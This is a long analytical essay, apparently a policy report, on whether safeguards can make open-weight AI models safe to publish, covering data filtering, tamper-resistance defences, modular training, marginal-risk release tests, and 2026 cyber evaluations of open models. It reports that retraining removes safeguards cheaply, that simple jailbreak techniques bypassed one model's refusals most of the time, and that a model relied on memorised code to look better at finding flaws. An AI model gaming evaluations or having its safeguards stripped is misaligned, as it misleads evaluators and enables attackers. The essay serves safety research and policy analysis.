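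Their filter first searched each document for terms taken from a collection of hazardous biology papers. It accepted documents with fewer than two such terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small language model then classified the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the model and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

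The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they could not compare the choices. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

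The team then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, and reports that the filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Ten thousand steps cost little, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data and the necessary skill could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100. The researchers ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But retraining restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest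 model, which has 3 billion parameters. The researchers, who include UK AISI staff, call safeguarding open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, because hazardous passages often occur in otherwise useful texts. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. The model trained without the individual words and fragments scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the subjects they wanted to keep. It was also ten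 times as resistant to retraining as a model that underwent unlearning after training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the discarded medical documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a large, roughly twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels. The method barely reduced general ability but did somewhat more harm to biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

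It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the Deep Ignorance models in mathematically equivalent forms. The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one disappeared, and in one comparison it reversed. These results come from a few short runs and do not show that filtering is useless. But the paper also proves mathematically that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. A developer therefore cannot certify a model as tamper-resistant just by showing that it left dangerous material out of the training data.

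### Making harmful retraining fail

Other researchers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model hard to retrain. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn the behaviour but try to make it lose its general ability in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker. For many of these defences, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model to resist it. But the developer has to choose the simulated attack before release, and a real attacker can train for longer.

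Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three settings, for 72 runs in all. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst group, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The defences had some success. One kept one of the models fairly safe throughout, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability. The researchers still conclude that such defences "should not yet be treated as durable protection".

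In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length, testing nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They also cite a review which found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best result confirmed by independent testers is several hundred. A company that relied on the inventor's own figures could therefore badly overestimate how well its safeguard resists tampering.

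Petropoulos and colleagues note that critics fault these methods for weakening a model's useful abilities or for being easy to circumvent, but think it is far too early to dismiss them. That seems fair as a judgement on the research, but a company deciding now whether to publish a dangerous model has to judge by the defences that already exist.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

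Even when filtering works, it misclassifies some documents and produces a model that cannot help legitimate specialists either. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the Deep Ignorance classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They and others have tried modular training, in which the developer trains one model on all the data but steers the dangerous knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can later remove.

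Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of a network for biology. During training, texts labelled as biology changed only that part, which they afterwards set to zero. Knowledge from unlabelled biology texts mostly ended up there too, which makes the method more tolerant of labelling mistakes. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia this way. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after unlearning. Training was 5 or 6% less efficient.

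The work that Amodei called promising in his July post for Anthropic came from Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module to a network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module learned from its own subject, while the core of the network learned mainly from general text. The developer of the imaginary Heron could then publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model only to approved laboratories.

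The 800-million-parameter modular model nearly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their training compute, and it performed almost as well as an ordinary model on general text. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the modular model performed on a removed subject like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering left performance at the 85% point. But they attacked the models with only about half a million tokens per subject, little more than 1% of what each module had learned from. They call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger attack to recover some of the removed knowledge. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

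Both methods require training a new model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to adapt an existing model if it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many small networks. The method adds new experts, moves biosecurity or cybersecurity knowledge into them, and removes those experts before public release. Many large open-weight models, including Inkling, have this design, so the method could suit them. However, it uses unlearning to remove knowledge left in the original parts, and other studies have repeatedly found unlearning easy to reverse.

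### How the attacks compare with the original training

The limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy, 1% of the original training cost, is a rough yardstick for these results. The shares below are calculated from the amounts of text in each experiment.

| Study | Parameters | Original training (tokens) | Retraining on the removed subject (tokens) | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.06% | Substantial resistance |
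| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.2 to 0.4% | Ability restored |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | About 21 billion | 2.1 million | 0.01% | Ability restored |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | 16 billion | 0.5 million | 0.003% | Held about as well as filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 3.7 billion | 92 million | 2.5% | Ability restored |

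The studies used different tests, so the table does not rank the methods. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text, an ability that probably recovers sooner. That may be why filtering appears to withstand hundreds of millions of tokens of further training in one study and a hundred thousand in another.

Only Shilov and colleagues' model needed more than 1%, and it was by far the smallest. The attack used 92 million tokens, equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the model's original training set, so the attacker had to teach it much of the subject again. It is hard to see how removal could do much better, since anyone with the right texts can teach the model what it missed.

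It is uncertain whether these methods would hold up better in frontier models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind unfiltered ones, and Roland and colleagues found the same in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In the protein models, recovery became harder as size increased. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing the filtering of whole documents took slightly less retraining in the largest model than in the smallest. Undoing the filtering of individual tokens took slightly more, and undoing their added suppression took about five times as much.

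### When the user supplies the missing information

A model trained without hazardous information can still use that information when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal processing of harmful material, struggled even with the abstract. But when the researchers retrained the models and also supplied the text, every defence they had tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

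Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness as filtering. Roland and colleagues' modular models probably share it, since removing a module is meant to produce something close to a filtered model. Defences that aim to preserve refusals do not depend on the model lacking knowledge, so they could in principle address this weakness, but only for as long as they survive retraining.

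O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model may add little when a person could find the information by searching without it. This is reasonable for facts that are easy to look up and use, but less reassuring for Heron, whose user may be able to find the papers but not follow them. A model that reasons well could explain the papers and work out which step had gone wrong, even if its training data had left out the subject. Filtering the training data therefore protects best when the necessary information is hard to find.

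### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

A developer can remove a subject from a model most cleanly when its texts are easy to recognise and few other tasks depend on it. Parts of dangerous biology meet both conditions. A model can write software, translate contracts and teach history without knowing how to modify a virus. But making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making weapons, so the separation is imperfect. OpenAI's attempt to limit the biology in gpt-oss also had no obvious effect.

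Filtering the training data is much less suited to hacking. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code closely, work out what it does and notice what the programmer overlooked. It needs the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could leave out guides to breaking into computers, but it could hardly leave out programming without ruining the product.

In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, the cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on the subject, while the core of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but that doesn't show it became worse at attacking computers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that they do overlap in hacking, since the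 model failed mostly because of poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which any developer would want to fix for harmless reasons.

Hackers also routinely supply information in the prompt. They can give the model the target's code or let it explore the target's network, so its weights need to contain little about that system. Keeping information out of the weights would therefore be a weak safeguard, even if a developer could do it.

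Removing knowledge from the weights is more promising for pathogens than for hacking, while defences outside the model can improve faster against hacking. A developer releasing open weights might therefore need a different solution for each danger, and a model rated High in both would need both solutions to work.

### Inkling and its two tests

Thinking Machines, a company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, explicitly includes defences outside the model in its release policy. In July 2026 it published the weights of Inkling, a model that uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. At the end of that month, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how it decides on such releases.

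To judge whether the model is safe, the company considers what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can get hold of it and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The company also asks whether the ecosystem is ready, which depends on whether organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools. Weights that are too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defences improve.

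Thinking Machines ran its own tests of Inkling, covering help with weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests involving images and audio. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

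Inkling refuses harmful requests well for an open model. Thinking Machines reports a safety score of 78.0% on FORTRESS, a test with disguised requests about weapons and violence, compared with 36.0% to 77.6% for the other open models it tested. Inkling also answered nearly all of the harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. But these scores are for the model as released, and the company said it was still studying how fine-tuning affects safety.

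Inkling's release is not evidence that safeguards can make a dangerous model safe to publish. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available. The company justified the release by comparing Inkling with other open models rather than by showing that its refusals survive retraining. It calls removing dangerous knowledge an active research question.

### Whether staged release is more than a delay

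For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. It might first offer a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers or access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only once the evidence supports it. These stages resemble the tiers that Özcan and colleagues describe, except that a model is meant to move through them over time. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that publishing Inkling does not commit the company to publishing its successors.

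In a staged release, the public does not get the weights until the last stage, so until then anyone who wants to run the model privately is no better off than under a ban. Staged release is a real alternative only if the risk of publishing falls in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, publishing Heron carries 100 units of risk and the limit is 10. If better defences halved the risk every six months, the risk would fall to the limit after about 20 months. If they halved it every five years, this would take almost 17 years, and hardly anyone would still want Heron by then.

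The shorter wait is plausible for some hacking abilities, if defenders with early access fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. But many organisations are slow to install patches, and new software brings new flaws, so the risk may stop falling before it reaches the limit. For biology, the longer wait seems more realistic.

Thinking Machines also recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse them. If the company expands access too slowly, what defenders learn will be out of date, and if it does so too quickly, they will not have had time to act on what they learn.

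Some staged releases end in publication, as when Z.AI published the full weights of GLM-5.3 after a period of restricted access. But a company that promises to choose the most open option the evidence supports still has to decide how much evidence is enough. It could keep a model on its own servers indefinitely, and earn money from it, while describing publication as a later stage. If it stated in advance the condition for publishing, such as a certain share of critical systems having installed fixes, outsiders could check whether it was delaying the release or refusing it.

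### What a safeguard above High would have to show

A developer with a model like Heron could satisfy a framework such as OpenAI's or Meta's in two ways. It could remove the dangerous ability so thoroughly that the model stays below High even after retraining. The framework would then require no further safeguards against that danger. Or it could accept the High rating and show that the safeguards in the weights keep the remaining risk low enough. Either way, it would have to test the retrained model, as Meta's framework already requires for open releases.

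The test would need to simulate a realistic attacker. OpenAI assumed one who could spend at least a million dollars on computing time, over 10,000 times the estimated cost of reversing the Deep Ignorance filter. The attacker should also be able to give the retrained model documents and web access, since that combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. Because published defences have often failed when other people tested them, independent testers should be free to choose their own attacks.

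The developer would also have to run the test on the ability that got the model classified as High. Most of the research has used stand-ins, such as medicine, Wikipedia's biology articles or harmless exam questions, in models with at most a few billion parameters. This is sensible for early research, and academics shouldn't build dangerous models just to test safeguards. But Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and a method that works on a model a hundredth of that size may not work on it.

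No published safeguard has passed such a test. Filtering and modular training come closest, because they withstand more retraining than unlearning does and reduce general ability only slightly, but an attacker with a modest budget can still overcome them. For now, a framework that requires adequate safeguards above High therefore rules out publishing the weights in practice. Muse Spark Open could be an exception if Meta's promised evaluation report shows that the model was High before safeguards and that the safeguards withstood retraining.

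## Whether to judge a release against existing open models

A developer whose safeguards cannot survive retraining can also argue that publishing its model would change little if people can already download something just as dangerous. Thinking Machines partly justified the release of Inkling this way. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It does not apply under a framework that limits absolute risk, meaning all the harm people could do with the model.

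### Two tests and four cases

Let *r* be the risk from a published model after an attacker has retrained it, and *R* the most risk the developer will accept. The absolute test is

*r < R.*

Let *B* be the risk that already exists because of comparable models anyone can download. If attackers use the most dangerous model they can get, the release adds *r − B*, and the marginal test is

*r − B < R.*

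In the earlier invented example, publishing Heron carries 100 units of risk and the limit is 10. If no similar model is available, Heron fails both tests. If another developer has already published a model that carries 95 units of risk, Heron adds only 5, so it passes the marginal test even though its total risk is ten times the absolute limit.

| | Release adds little risk | Release adds a lot of risk |
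|---|---|---|
| Model below the capability threshold | Both tests allow release | Both tests allow release |
| Model above the threshold, with no safeguard that survives retraining | The absolute test bars release, the marginal test allows it | Both tests bar release |

For a model below the threshold, judging a release by its total risk gives the same result as judging it by the risk it adds to existing open models, because the added risk cannot exceed the total. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was below the threshold and that it added little beyond other open models. The two tests give different results for a model that is above the threshold but adds little risk.

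### The case for counting only the added risk

A developer can control only the risk that its own release would add. If an attacker can already download an open model as capable as Heron, keeping Heron private deprives honest users of it without preventing the attack.

Frameworks also already measure danger against a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a baseline that includes only tools from 2021, while the baseline in Meta's uplift studies includes existing AI models. So the practical disagreement is whether the baseline should stay at a fixed date or move forward as developers publish stronger models.

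Judging a release by the risk it adds beyond existing open models makes the verdict depend heavily on timing, because those models keep improving. The same model could fail the test in January and pass it in July. Aspen Digital quotes the security-testing company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, was not the next Mythos, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, "but it would have been if it had been released half a year earlier."

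But the benefits of a release shrink in the same way. If a model as good as Heron is already available, honest users have most of what Heron would give them. They may still gain from a better licence, a smaller file or more competition. A developer cannot fairly discount the risks of a release because similar models exist and still count its benefits in full.

Two models with the same test scores can also add different amounts of risk. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A new open model that matched an older one but cost much less to run could therefore add considerable risk. So could a new model whose abilities complemented an older one's, since attackers can divide work between models. Meta says it may test for this by splitting a dangerous task into parts.

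Developers can also overestimate *B*. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training. A developer that relied on the public benchmarks would think existing open models were stronger than they are, and would therefore think its own release more harmless than it is.

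### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to the marginal test is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer applies the test with a limit of 10 units of added risk. One publishes a model with 9 units of risk. Another may then publish a model with 18, because it adds only 9, and a third may publish one with 27. After eleven such releases, the most dangerous open model has 99 units, and Heron would add 1. Every release passed the test, but the total risk is almost ten times the limit. An absolute test with the same limit would have stopped the 18-unit model.

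Wallace and colleagues had this problem in mind when they advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well. Supporters of the marginal test can fairly reply that the total will often rise anyway, because some developers apply no test at all. But *B* depends partly on the releases it is used to justify. Other developers can build on a published model or feel pressure to match it, so publishing 9 units today may bring the 18-unit model forward.

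One remedy is to measure added risk from a fixed date. Developers could compare every model with what was available on 1 January, for example, and move the date only once defences had improved. The models' combined added risk would then have to stay below 10. Until the date moved, this would work much like the absolute test, and somebody would have to decide when it was safe to move it.

### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

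OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a fixed baseline but allows exceptions. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the same kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

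The condition about overall risk is a marginal test. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it makes the exception much more useful for hosted models than for open ones. Suppose OpenAI wanted to publish a model that was High in hacking because another company had already done so. Better refusals would be enough to make OpenAI's model more protective than the other company's if the two were compared as released. But if they were compared after an attacker had retrained both, neither would have much protection left, and OpenAI could hardly claim to be doing better. The framework does not specify which comparison to use. For a model behind an API, OpenAI could relax its filters slightly and still easily meet the condition.

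Anthropic had a similar clause in its May 2025 policy. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic extends this reasoning to its whole plan, since it no longer promises to follow its industry recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind's assessors consider the safeguards on comparable public models, among other factors, so they could make the same argument.

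Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies'. It uses the comparison to predict what the new model will be able to do, which tests it needs and which safeguards might suit it. It then publishes the other models' results for context. No provision allows Meta to release a dangerous model because the rest of the model's reference class is also dangerous.

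Meta's test for whether a danger is "net new", by contrast, excludes what people can do with general-purpose AI, so the spread of open models does not raise the baseline. The hacking scenarios likewise depend on whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta could therefore still rate its next hacking model High, even if many other companies had published such models.

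Meta has left itself some flexibility after that point. It considers evaluations of other models and incidents involving them when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. It may also re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". If publishing dangerous weights became normal, Meta could use that phrase to justify weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, it has not listed conditions it would have to meet before weakening its safeguards.

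### How far open models trail closed ones

Under a marginal test, the length of a delay depends on how soon open models catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. Its testers took a leading open model, found the closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between the release dates.

UK AISI based the lower figure on 70 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years in the field. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. Import AI (2026) gives the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as 4.3 months.

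The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods for them.

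Other estimates are similar. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, both in hacking and overall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a combined index of hacking benchmarks (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Source | Abilities compared | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
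|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Overall | Several | 4 to 8 months |

These estimates are averages over many tasks, but a threshold usually concerns one dangerous ability. An open model could be seven months behind overall and much closer in that ability. None of them covers biological weapons specifically, and UK AISI warns against applying its figures to anything except hacking.

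### The official evaluation of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's promised deadline for releasing the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places the model well below the best closed models but above GLM-5.2.

Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20.

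On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has been given access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

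### Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers published an analysis comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that both models could build complete exploits without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a separate set of 100 tasks,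 which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

One of the researchers also set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, spending less than an hour of their time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

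Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in this result, but other testers also found a large advance. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a news report (日本時事新聞 (2026), in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3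 cheated its way to correct answers*).

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had relied on its memory of the original code. Pogorelec adds that closed models do this too, so it may not much affect how GLM-5.3 compares with them, but it could make all of these models look better at finding new flaws than they are. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails leading models.

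GLM-5.3 was a clear advance on earlier open models. It had a 12% success rate on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws. If Kimi K3 had shared that success rate, the chance of it failing on all of them would have been about 0.5%, although the two groups of testers may have set up the benchmark differently. A developer applying the marginal test in August could therefore not have treated GLM-5.3 as equivalent to existing open models. Whether the added risk was acceptable would depend on the developer's limit. The argument that a release adds little risk is much stronger for the next model with the same abilities.

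### Whether an open model has crossed a closed developer's threshold

At least one open model has almost certainly crossed a capability threshold by the standards that closed developers apply to their own models. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, and the open model GLM-5.2 matched it on UK AISI's short tasks in June. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly as a precaution, so this match alone does not establish whether GLM-5.2 reached the High threshold.

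GLM-5.3 provides better evidence. One example of a High result in Meta's framework is a model that produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software, where exploiting the flaw could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. A web page that steals files from anyone using a popular browser plausibly qualifies. The browser attack that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical was more severe because it could run commands on the computer.

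Kimi K3's success on The Last Ones would not be enough under Meta's other example, in which the model would have to get through a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms, because The Last Ones has no such alarms.

The best evidence on chemistry and biology is still Meta's April comparison, in which one open-weight model did almost as well as Muse Spark. Meta rated Muse Spark High because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, and by the same reasoning it could not have ruled this out for the open model.

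### What supporters of open models reply

Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed developers. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added programs to screen requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is included in the released weights, and critics made a similar point.

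*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking. In its view, the release lent credibility to both sides of the dispute. Anthropic's researchers accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, likewise describes a model that could help companies secure their systems or reach hackers.

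These replies are about benefits, so they do not show that GLM-5.3 added little risk. Supporters have a better argument based on the time that had passed since April. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic always expected the ability to spread, and had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing. If the restriction was meant to buy time, supporters can reasonably ask how much time is enough. The answer depends on how many of those vulnerabilities had been repaired in the systems people use, which the count of discoveries does not include.

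### How long each test would delay a release

Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold in month 0, and open models reach the same level in month *L*, which on UK AISI's estimate falls between 4 and 7. A developer whose own model is ready in month *m* would have to wait

*max(0, L − m)*

months under the marginal test. The absolute test sets no date. It bars release until better safeguards or stronger defences bring the model's total risk below *R*.

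| Developer | Absolute test | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model in month 0 | No release date | Waits 4 to 7 months |
| Reaches the level in month 5, after another developer published in month 4 | No release date | Can publish at once |
| Reaches the level before anyone has published | No release date | Waits until someone else publishes |

Mythos Preview is a good check on the estimate, which implies that open models should have caught up with it between 7 August and 7 November, counting from 7 April. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on schedule, around 28 August, the wait was 143 days, or 4.7 months, about a tenth of which was due to Z.ai's own two-week delay. Anthropic could then have argued under a marginal test for publishing a model that could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview, whereas GLM-5.3 would have made no difference under an absolute test.

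A model has to pass the marginal test in every dangerous domain, so the delay depends on the domain where open models take longest to catch up. If they caught up after five months in hacking but twelve in biology, a developer with a model above both thresholds would have to wait twelve months to release it. By then the developer would probably have a better model that was also too dangerous to release. Developers who followed the test could release models that matched the best open ones, but not models far ahead of them.

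The calculation also assumes that some developer publishes without waiting. Anthropic's wait would have lasted under five months only because Z.ai published first. If every developer applied the marginal test, and the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 added more risk than *R*, nobody could make a jump that large. Open models could still advance in smaller steps, as in the example of eleven releases, but *L* might then be years instead of months.
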